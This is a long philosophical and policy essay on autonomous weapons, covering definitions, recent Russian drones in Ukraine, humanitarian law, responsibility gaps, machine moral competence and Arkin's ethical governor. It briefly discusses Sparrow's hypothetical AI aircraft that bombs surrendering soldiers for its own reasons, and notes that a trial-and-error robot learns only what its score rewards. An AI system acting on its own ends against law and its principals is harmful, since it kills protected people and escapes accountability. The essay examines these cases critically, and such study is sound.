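# Machine Autonomy, Moral Competence and Accountability for Autonomous Weapons

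## What autonomous weapons are and what the rules of war ask of them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human. Landmines fit this definition, as do naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles and, by most accounts, a few of the attack drones that Russia has flown in Ukraine since 2025. Armed forces want autonomy because these weapons react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to an operator. Critics doubt that a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighting soldier from a surrendering one, and they ask who would answer for its mistakes.

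The US Department of Defense has used much the same definition since 2012. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the department's revised directive covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator can override. To "engage" a target means to apply force to it.

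In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, weight or sound. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a certain military vehicle, and strikes if they match. As a result, the ICRC says, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

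A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, for example if a pressure plate triggers it. The definition also excludes many sophisticated machines. A drone that flies itself to a set of coordinates, or keeps its lock on a vehicle that a pilot has picked, falls outside it because only navigation or tracking is automated, not the choice of target. The ICRC also excludes software that only helps officers decide what to attack.

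### Approving, interrupting, or neither

Writers usually sort autonomous weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a person watching interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without anyone approving the target or watching to interrupt it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that, in the Pentagon's terms, a weapon with a human in the loop is roughly "semi-autonomous", while one with a human on the loop is "operator-supervised" and already counts as autonomous.

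If an operator who can only interrupt a weapon looks away, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval for each attack would not fire. Armed forces accept weapons that operators can only interrupt mainly where approval would take too long. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive, for example, allowed supervised weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop in other cases, although many people believe it does.

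One machine can move between these categories without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends both on what the system can do and on whether a military chooses to let it act.

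The line is also blurred in the written definition, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a target that a human chose.

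### From the landmine to the V2U

A landmine can only detect that its trigger has been tripped and explode. No one approves the explosion or can stop it. In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, the computer scientist Hellström therefore calls the landmine fully autonomous, but rates it very low in "autonomous power", his measure of how much an agent can do on its own.

A Tomahawk cruise missile does far more, but it is less autonomous in the sense that matters here. It finds its route by tracking its own motion, comparing radar readings of the ground's height with a stored map, and, near the end, matching camera images against stored pictures of the target area. People picked the target before launch, so the Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon system on the ICRC's definition. Usage varies, though. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) counts cruise missiles among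 existing autonomous weapons, and he mentions one, the SLAM-ER, that could choose a target for itself after reaching its area of operations.

The Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since the 1980s, is a rotating machine gun that protects ships from missiles. In automatic mode it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, using a computerised radar that estimates the speed and direction of approaching objects. A crew member can supervise, but has very little time to object.

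Samsung's SGR-1 is a fixed sentry gun for the Korean Demilitarized Zone. It detects and identifies targets by day or night with laser range finders, low-light and thermal cameras and infrared sensors, and it can carry a machine gun or a non-lethal acoustic device. An operator can control it remotely, but it also has an automatic mode in which it fires on its own. Its expected targets are people, which makes it a harder case than the Phalanx.

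According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and nearly always with an operator supervising. Mines are the major exception. Two Russian drones also do not fit this pattern.

The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it does not have to rely on satellite navigation. Its onboard software searches for a target, selects one and steers the drone into it. Accounts differ on whether a human can take control during the flight. Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals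 Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, reports that an operator can fly the drone manually through a mobile-phone SIM card. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes intercepted drones that lacked the parts for operator control, and judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone.

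The other drone is a modified Molniya, a cheap aircraft that looks like a hobbyist's model. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that on 6 July 2026 one flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. According to a summary by the Russian outlet The Insider, operators directed the drone to that gas station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the target on the last stretch, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building.

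The evidence that the drone acted autonomously comes largely from wreckage. An Uzbek account of the same investigation, Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026), reports video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and no radio signals from any of the roughly six drones in the group. Investigators also found a small computer made by the American company Nvidia and, according to Katola (2026) in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, unencrypted object-recognition software. Experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia inflicted with no human in the loop, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, although CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U. All of this comes from one newspaper investigation and from experts and officials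 on one side of the war. The evidence is good for what the drone carried but weaker for what its software did in the final seconds.

Even if every detail is right, people chose the gas station and the drone chose the propane tank, so whether the drone was fully autonomous depends on which of the two counts as the target. Ukraine's own AI-equipped drones are mostly less autonomous than this. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that helps with recognition, tracking and the last stretch of flight, but typically does not find, select and attack targets entirely on its own.

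### What an attacker has to judge

International humanitarian law, the body of treaties and custom that governs fighting, has no rules specific to autonomous weapons apart from those on mines. Its general rules apply, and each requires a judgement about a particular situation.

Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them, but soldiers may shoot him during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy, even though both thefts would look the same on camera.

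Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it never justifies breaking another rule. For objects, the closest thing to a working test is the definition of a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front meets that test while it carries them. Once it has been returned to its owner, destroying it is unlikely to bring the attacker any military advantage, and the truck is a civilian object again, even though it looks the same.

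Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who wants to destroy a radar beside a block of flats has to estimate how many residents are at home, what will happen to them if the blast also cuts off their water (foreseeable indirect harm counts), and how much destroying the radar will help her side. If her side has just cancelled the air raid that the radar threatened, the same expected casualties may now be excessive.

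The law also protects fighters who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious, and it forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Recognising surrender requires judging what a gesture means. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may move much like one about to shoulder it. Even the white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate.

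A soldier with a rifle makes these judgements when firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them when activating it, before the target, time and place of each strike are known. The ICRC concludes that a commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is conceivable for a weapon that responds only to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It is almost impossible for a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying troops, because fleeing civilians drive the same trucks. Attackers must also do everything feasible to call off an attack once they learn that the target is civilian, but they cannot call off a drone that has no antenna.

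The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reported that states were due to discuss the possible basis for an agreement in Geneva in November 2026. The ICRC's claim that nobody can reduce the judgements the law requires to code is more open to dispute. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, set a lower standard. It argued that a robot need only break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, and that soldiers sometimes kill out of stress or revenge, which a robot would not. This argument about results does not answer the ICRC's other point, that the law places the duty to judge on people, however well the machine performs.

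### Causing a death and answering for it

When such a weapon kills the wrong person, "who was responsible?" can mean several things. The loosest sense is causal and covers anyone or anything that contributed to the death, so being responsible in this sense settles very little about blame. In Zaporizhzhia, the causes include the drone, its failure to clear a building, the operators who sent it and the engineers who trained its software. They even include Nvidia, which does not sell the computer in Russia, though Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets.

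An agent is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame the agent for it. Hellström starts from Aristotle, who held that the agent must be able to make decisions, the act must originate in the agent, and the agent must be aware of what it is doing. Most people would say that a landmine meets none of these conditions.

Accountability is the obligation to explain an act and to face consequences for it. An officer can be accountable for a mistake in her unit, and lose her post over it, without deserving moral blame. Legal liability is narrower because it depends on what a court may impose under existing law. It does not always require a guilty mind or even a human being. Companies can be sued and punished, as Hellström observes. In practice these concepts overlap, and moral opinion shapes the law over time, but an argument that confuses them can make a machine seem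 more answerable than it is.

Sparrow's best-known example is a hard case for all of them. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It acted with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it: the machine, its programmers, the officer who sent it, or no one. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, partly because this respects the enemy and partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

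This raises the questions of whether a machine that acts more on its own thereby becomes better able to judge right from wrong, and whether anyone, human or machine, can still be held to account for what it does. Sparrow connects the two by saying that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand", so nobody else can be responsible for an act that comes from an agent's own ends. But by autonomy he means the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning from experience. Lin and colleagues mean only that a machine can operate for extended periods without external control, and they deliberately set moral responsibility aside. The Phalanx and the V2U are autonomous in Lin and colleagues' sense, and nothing known about their design suggests that they are autonomous in Sparrow's.

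Moral competence is the ability to behave acceptably because of the considerations that make the behaviour acceptable. If more independence gave a machine this ability, the machine might be responsible for its own attacks, and its programmers and commanders would have some claim to be excused. Otherwise, one of those people has to answer for an attack whose target none of them picked. If none of them can fairly be held responsible, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

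## Whether acting independently implies moral competence

Writers on autonomous weapons often say that a weapon "decides" whom to attack. Deciding whom to kill is a moral decision if anything is, so the word invites an argument that few people would defend once they saw it written out:

1. The weapon is autonomous.
2. An autonomous agent chooses its own ends, for reasons that it can assess and revise.
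3. An agent that chooses its ends in this way can make moral decisions.
4. Therefore, the weapon can make moral decisions.

The conclusion follows only if "autonomous" has the same meaning in the first two lines, but neither operational nor moral autonomy makes both lines true. If the word means operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without human help or approval, then the Phalanx and the V2U are autonomous. But line 2 is false of them, because they don't choose their own ends; people decided what each was for before switching it on. If the word means moral autonomy, the capacity that line 2 describes, then line 2 is true by definition, but line 1 is false of every weapon known to have been built.

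Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, draws the same distinction by separating weapons that are autonomous from an AI that has autonomy. One of his examples is a future drone that could carry out a "signature strike" by itself. Such a strike targets unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern associated with terrorism. Nobody would tell this drone which men to hit, and if it used machine learning, it could find the pattern without anyone specifying it. Bellaby still regards the drone as an object of its operators' will, because it can act only within the limits they set. In his view, the layers of learning merely create an illusion that the machine made the decision. Bellaby opposes these weapons, but some of their defenders agree with him on this point. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes the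 armed robots of the near future as "mechanically autonomous" but not morally autonomous, since they "inherit their goals from us".

A learning machine's ability to surprise the people who built it does not show that it has goals of its own. A chess program regularly makes moves its programmers did not expect, but it has never considered whether to try to win. The surprise shows only that the programmers could not foresee how the program would pursue the goal they gave it.

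### Independence and moral sensitivity on separate scales

If operational autonomy and moral competence are different things, it should be possible to measure them separately. Hellström's "autonomous power" measures operational autonomy. He began with a common definition from AI research, in which an autonomous agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. A thermostat meets this definition, and Hellström points out that a landmine does too. He doubts that anyone can say what an "own agenda" is without using equally human notions such as free will, which makes it hard to exclude the mine on the grounds that its agenda is really its maker's. So he asked instead how much an agent can do on its own.

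His answer has three parts. "Actions" are the ways the agent can affect the world. "Interactions" are its awareness of its surroundings and its adaptation to them. "Decisions" are the algorithm that turns what the agent senses into what it does, including any ability to learn. A landmine needs nobody's help, so it is fully autonomous, but it scores low on all three because it can only explode when its trigger trips.

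Hellström plotted a range of weapons and robots on a chart with autonomous power on the horizontal axis and lethality on the vertical axis. Lethality is roughly the number of deaths to expect when people use something as intended, so an airliner does not count as very lethal even though hijackers can kill thousands with one. Knives, guns and the atomic bomb are all on the left of the chart, with the bomb far above the others. The crossbow has slightly more than zero autonomous power because it carries the arrow to the target by itself. Cruise missiles are further right, and the Phalanx and the SGR-1 are further still because they classify what they detect and may fire as a result. A dotted line marks off the machines that Hellström thinks raise the ethical questions, which are those that can kill through fairly complex processing of their own. He placed the items by intuition and warns that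 the axes may not be linear, so the chart cannot support fine comparisons.

Neither axis measures anything moral. A robot vacuum cleaner has much more autonomous power than a machine gun, but no more moral competence. Hellström predicts that people will hold robots more responsible as the robots' autonomous power grows, but he adds that people may not be justified in doing so.

Four years before Hellström's article, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen proposed a scheme that does include a moral scale in their book *Moral Machines* (2008). Its two axes are autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has little autonomy but considerable ethical sensitivity, because it can identify the morally important features of a case but does not act on them. A machine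 can therefore become more autonomous without becoming more ethically sensitive, and vice versa.

Wallach and Allen divided the space between the axes of autonomy and sensitivity into three regions, two of which Lin and colleagues apply to military robots. A machine has operational morality when its designers have foreseen every situation it will meet and programmed a suitable response to each. The machine does not evaluate consequences or work out which rules apply, because people have already done so. A machine has functional morality when it can assess and respond to moral considerations itself. The third region, full moral agency, requires a high degree of both autonomy and sensitivity, and so far only humans clearly qualify.

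The Phalanx has operational morality. According to Hellström, it fires automatically only inside a "kill box", a zone that civilians are not allowed to enter. It does not have to recognise civilians, because people have arranged to keep them out. This works for a gun fixed to a ship, but Hellström expects it to be of little use for robots that move around freely, since they would keep meeting situations that nobody had prepared for.

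### Five elements of moral competence

"Ethical sensitivity" is still a vague phrase. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), by the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, breaks moral competence down into five elements that engineers could try to build.

The most basic requirement of moral competence is a system of norms. People apply different norms in an office and a bathroom, learn new ones when they move to another country, and change which norm takes priority as circumstances change. A morally competent robot would have to do the same. It would also need a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations of them, and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.

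The third element, moral cognition and affect, covers noticing violations and judging the people who commit them. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75 percent of people think she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they no longer doubt it, but if they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they conclude it was an accident. A robot would have to revise its judgement in the same way. It might not need feelings to do so, since people can make moral judgements without much emotion. However, Malle and Scheutz expect that a robot that condemned child abuse in a flat voice would upset its human partners.

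To decide and act morally, a robot must do more than imitate good behaviour. It must represent the problem, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and choose an action within the limits set by norms. It must also be able to take blame into account in later decisions. It does not need free will in any deep metaphysical sense.

Finally, moral communication includes criticising others and explaining oneself. People expect a justification for intentional harm. For accidental harm, such as unintended civilian deaths, they expect to hear what caused it and how the agent could have prevented it.

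Comparing the Phalanx with an imaginary infantry robot shows how autonomy relates to these elements. The robot searches houses with a squad of soldiers. It moves by itself, recognises people and weapons, and can interpret orders as loose as "secure that hill". Its makers have stored the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when its forces may shoot, in its memory and given it a language model to discuss them.

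| Element | Phalanx | Imaginary infantry robot |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | None. It responds to the speed and direction of objects, and people keep civilians out of the kill box. | Partial. It can find the rules for a house search, but may not see when an unusual case changes their order of priority. |
| Moral vocabulary | None. | Good. It can use words such as "civilian", "excessive" and "excuse" correctly. |
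| Moral cognition and affect | None. It classifies radar tracks, not wrongs. | Partial. It can recognise a violation that someone describes to it, but may miss one through a smoky doorway. It has no known feelings. |
| Moral decision and action | None. It weighs no values. | Unclear. This depends on whether the rules actually affect what it shoots at. |
| Moral communication | None. | Good on the surface. It can give a reason for a shot, but perhaps not the one that produced the shot. |

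Operational autonomy does not imply moral competence. The Phalanx has been able to fire without anyone's approval since the 1980s, and it has none of the five elements. The infantry robot does better, but only because the example gives it rules and a language model. If the army required a sergeant to approve each shot, the robot would become less autonomous, but its column of the table would not change. If the army instead let it fire freely and deleted the rules of engagement, it would become more autonomous and less competent.

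Moral decision and action is the part of moral competence that matters most in a weapon, and a robot's conversation is poor evidence of it. Malle and Scheutz note that young children can detect many violations of norms but have trouble applying norms to their own plans. A robot might likewise correctly explain why soldiers must not shoot prisoners, while a separate targeting program chose whom to shoot without using that explanation.

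There is also some doubt about what the five elements measure. Malle and Scheutz say they are not defining "true" moral competence. They list what ordinary people expect of one another, and they predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it seems to have norms and any one of the other elements, which is a low bar for an armed machine. Schmiljun (2018) objects in *Robot Morality* that the approach oversimplifies competence by treating it as a set of functions, that each component is inconsistent, and that all of them are closely tied to the idea of a person, which raises the question of whether a competent machine would be a person. The list is still useful for finding what a machine lacks, but it is less useful for showing that a machine that seems to have all five elements behaves well for the reasons that make its behaviour acceptable.

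### What a robot would need in an open-ended setting

There is a better argument for connecting autonomy with moral competence. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that for many military tasks a robot is useful only if it can tell combatants from noncombatants, as human soldiers must. A robot patrolling a city by itself may meet a boy with a toy rifle, a wounded gunman, or a driver who has not understood the signs at a checkpoint. Its designers cannot list all such cases in advance, and the right response to each depends on morally relevant facts. So if the robot reliably acts well, it must be sensitive to those facts.

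Lin and colleagues give similar reasons why operational morality will not be enough. As robots become more autonomous, they will encounter things their designers did not anticipate, or people will use them in places they were not built for. The software may also be so complex that engineers cannot predict how it will respond to new inputs. Such a robot would need functional morality.

This argument seems sound, but its conclusion is about robots that act well, and a robot can also patrol a city by itself and act badly. The V2U already searches an area and picks a target without relying on an operator, and nothing known about its design suggests that it estimates how many civilians are nearby. The argument does show that autonomy creates a need for moral competence. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *Affective Computing* (1997) that the more freedom a machine has, the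 more it will need moral standards. But a machine can have this need without meeting it, just as a learner driver can be left without an instructor before having the judgement to drive alone.

The need for moral competence might still lead armies to build it, and to some extent this is likely. An army that wants to use robots in cities has to stop them from shooting its own soldiers, and it will test for that. It has less incentive to test whether they recognise a surrender, because mistakes would harm people on the other side. Similarly, if a robot learns by trial and error and its score goes down when it hits a friendly vehicle but not when it hits an ambulance, it will learn to avoid only the friendly vehicle. How much competence an army gets will depend on what it rewards and tests for, and more autonomous robots could be harder to test.

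Even a robot that identified civilians perfectly might not be morally competent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes noticing a morally relevant fact from treating it as a reason. In her example, Aleks can walk home by a quick route on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower one on which nobody gets hurt. He needs to notice that someone would be injured and count this against taking the quick route. Semler adds that he must be able to decide differently if the reasons were different. A robot used to massacre civilians could correctly identify every civilian, which is a morally relevant fact, and use that information to choose its victims.

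### Sullins on robots as moral agents

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, the philosopher John Sullins (2006) thinks that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person if it met three requirements. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must be explainable only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. In his view, a robot nurse that met all three would be a moral agent even if it had no consciousness.

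Sullins uses "autonomous" in the engineers' sense, to mean that nobody else directly controls the machine. He says this is not sufficient for moral agency, since bacteria and computer viruses are also autonomous in this sense. For him, whether a robot is a moral agent depends mostly on the other two requirements. So although he is among the writers most willing to grant robots moral status, he does not accept the argument in the four lines above.

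Sullins's main opponent is Selmer Bringsjord, who illustrated his view with a laboratory robot called PERI. PERI can hold on to a globe, which stands for doing something good, or drop it, which stands for doing something bad. A program written by people determines which it does. Adding a random element would make PERI less predictable, but its action would then result from chance, so Bringsjord concludes that it could never be a moral agent. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry also shape human beings, so if being shaped from outside rules out moral agency, nobody is a moral agent.

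This is a good reply to the demand for complete freedom, but a weaker defence of PERI. A person brought up to hate a neighbouring people can later question that upbringing, and some do. PERI cannot evaluate whether dropping the globe is bad, because nothing in its program represents the question. People differ from PERI in that they can assess and revise their reasons, even if that ability came from their upbringing.

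The requirement about intention has a different weakness, because it depends on how an observer explains the robot's behaviour. Suppose the infantry robot lowers its rifle when a child appears in a doorway. The soldiers watching naturally assume that it meant to spare her, but they are wrong. An engineer reads the robot's records and finds that it ignores small targets because they waste ammunition. Sullins accounts for such differences between observers with "levels of abstraction", meaning that whether something is an agent depends on how finely one describes it. He has a point, since human beings also look like mere mechanisms when described in enough detail. But moral competence depends on what caused the robot to lower its rifle, and that cause is the same however finely one describes the robot. Semler calls accounts like Sullins's highly revisionary, because they introduce new and more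 inclusive criteria for moral agency.

In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory make a further objection. They grant that a robot might choose between actions, label them right or wrong, and explain its choices, but they ask the reader to imagine a man called John who can do all of this and cannot care about anything. People would worry about letting John loose in society even if he had always behaved perfectly, and would want to know whether any concern he showed was genuine. St Amant and colleagues put the robots of 2018 in the same category as John. Malle and Scheutz would answer that people recognise caring from behaviour, such as a willingness to help and to give something priority, and that this counts for more than the internal structure behind it. The worry about John is reasonable, but it may be mostly about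 what he will do next, since his good behaviour could stop at any time if it rests on nothing he cares about. A robot whose good behaviour had some other stable cause would be less worrying in this respect.

In a later version of his essay, Sullins compares robots used in war and police work to guard dogs. He concludes that such a robot may be able to make some moral decisions, but that most of the praise or blame for what it does belongs to the people who own and operate it.

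### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no machine could be morally competent enough to kill in war. Part of their case was that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a programmer to write down. The other part, as Simpson (2024) summarises it in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, was that even weapons that made moral decisions as well as humans would be impermissible, because they could not make them for the right reasons. Simpson considers this argument unsound.

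Purves and his co-authors begin with just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. The tradition requires a right intention, which they apply to individual fighters as well as to states. They imagine a soldier who joins the army out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group but shoots only lawful targets. Something seems wrong with sending him to war, even though his conduct is lawful. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier, who obeys the rules but cannot appreciate moral reasons. They say that acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. On their view, a machine has no such attitudes and so resembles the sociopath, and deploying large numbers of autonomous weapons would be like adopting a policy of sending sociopaths to war.

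Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) uses made-up numbers to test how much acting for moral reasons should count. In its example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and often misreads the scene, and so attacks the wrong target 20 percent of the time. A weapon that cannot act for moral reasons at all does so 5 percent of the time. In a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier means fifteen more attacks on the wrong target. Purves and his co-authors say that the lack of right reasons always counts against using the weapon, but that a large enough improvement in results could outweigh it. Their position is therefore much weaker than a ban, and it makes the decision depend on error rates in combat, which are hard to measure.

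*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) raises another difficulty. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but not certain to, and some will kill out of hatred. A machine that cannot act for the right reason cannot act for a wrong one either, which the paper considers preferable. It argues that soldiers' motives are a reason to prefer them to machines only if the soldiers are ideal. This argument depends on a bad reason being worse than none, and the example of a racist soldier suggests that it is. His hatred is objectionable in itself, and it also makes him dangerous whenever he thinks nobody is looking.

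Semler challenges the claim that machines cannot act for reasons. She argues that the mental states that explain action do not require consciousness, by which she means experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of this, without the belief feeling like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. Semler says that an agent without consciousness acts for a moral reason if it believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason.

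In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma asked whether moral agency requires consciousness. According to St Amant and colleagues, he concluded that a robot would need consciousness to understand right and wrong. He relied on the "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following instructions for matching symbols, without understanding the answers. Semler agrees that following a moral rulebook would not amount to understanding, but she describes understanding as a set of abilities, including explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but new case. She sees no reason why these abilities should require conscious experience. Neither side has shown that the other is wrong about what understanding is,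 so the claim that machines could never act for moral reasons looks overconfident.

Semler argues about what is possible in principle and does not claim that existing AI systems possess moral concepts, so her argument does not support the view that present weapons do. Her condition that an agent would act differently if its reasons were different does suggest a test. In the case of the requisitioned truck that soldiers have returned to its owner, a weapon that responded to the reasons for attacking would hold its fire once it learned of the return. If it fired anyway, it would be responding to the truck's appearance. A weapon could pass this test because somebody had programmed that exception, so the tester would also need to try cases that the designers had not thought of.

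In their argument from right reasons, Purves and his co-authors accept that a landmine able to distinguish soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They add that the lives it spared might outweigh this objection. But it is strange that sparing civilians should introduce a new objection at all. We don't object to a bullet for lacking good reasons, because a bullet does not choose anything. The objection applies to the improved mine only if its sorting of people counts as a choice that calls for reasons, and Purves and his co-authors deny that machines can have reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that both this argument and Sparrow's presuppose something incoherent. That criticism seems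 fair in this case, and if the mine only sorts people, the reasons that matter are those of the people who laid it.

Bellaby thinks that an AI with the autonomy to choose its own ends could reflect on its instructions and reject them, which would make it too unpredictable to use as a weapon. If he is right, armies have good reason never to build the kind of machine that could be fully morally competent. But human soldiers can also reject their instructions, and military law even expects them to refuse plainly criminal orders. Commanders can still rely on soldiers because they have long experience of which orders people will refuse, and they have no such experience with machines.

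## Moral rules programmed into a weapon

Even if autonomy does not bring moral competence, engineers might program a weapon to follow moral rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known attempt, funded by the US Army's research office. The Mobile Robot Lab's web page for the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience". The project's main product was the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules before the weapon can carry it out.

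### Why a robot might obey the law better than a soldier

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, is convinced that robots can behave better than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. Lin and colleagues also compare robots with human soldiers.

His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who sees a stranger reach into a coat may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot can wait or move closer to look, risking at worst the loss of a machine. It also need not feel fear or anger. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that detects objects through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person could.

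Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe. He says this probably contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also hopes that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations and that its presence might discourage some violations.

For evidence of how soldiers behave, he relies on a survey that US Army experts carried out in Iraq in 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that it covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 percent of all respondents thought that all non-combatants should count as insurgents.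 Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

These answers are disturbing, but most of them concern attitudes. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreating people. But the acts they admitted were kicks and broken property, and these figures do not measure unlawful killings, which the governor is meant to prevent. The numbers are also in some doubt, since Arkin's figure implies that 55 percent of soldiers would report a killing, while a later article in *The Lancet* gives 44 percent for the same survey.

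*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) also reports a test of a cheaper remedy. Officers in one brigade in Iraq led their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 percent before the training to 5.0 percent three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had taken the course knew which answers their officers wanted. Still, if an hour or so of discussion can make this much difference, Arkin's robots should have to behave better than well-trained soldiers, not just better than the soldiers of 2006.

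The larger gap in Arkin's comparison is that he had no figures for how robots behave in combat, so his argument is a forecast. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls it by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomous weapons. Sparrow, an opponent, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, though he still finds such targeting ethically problematic.

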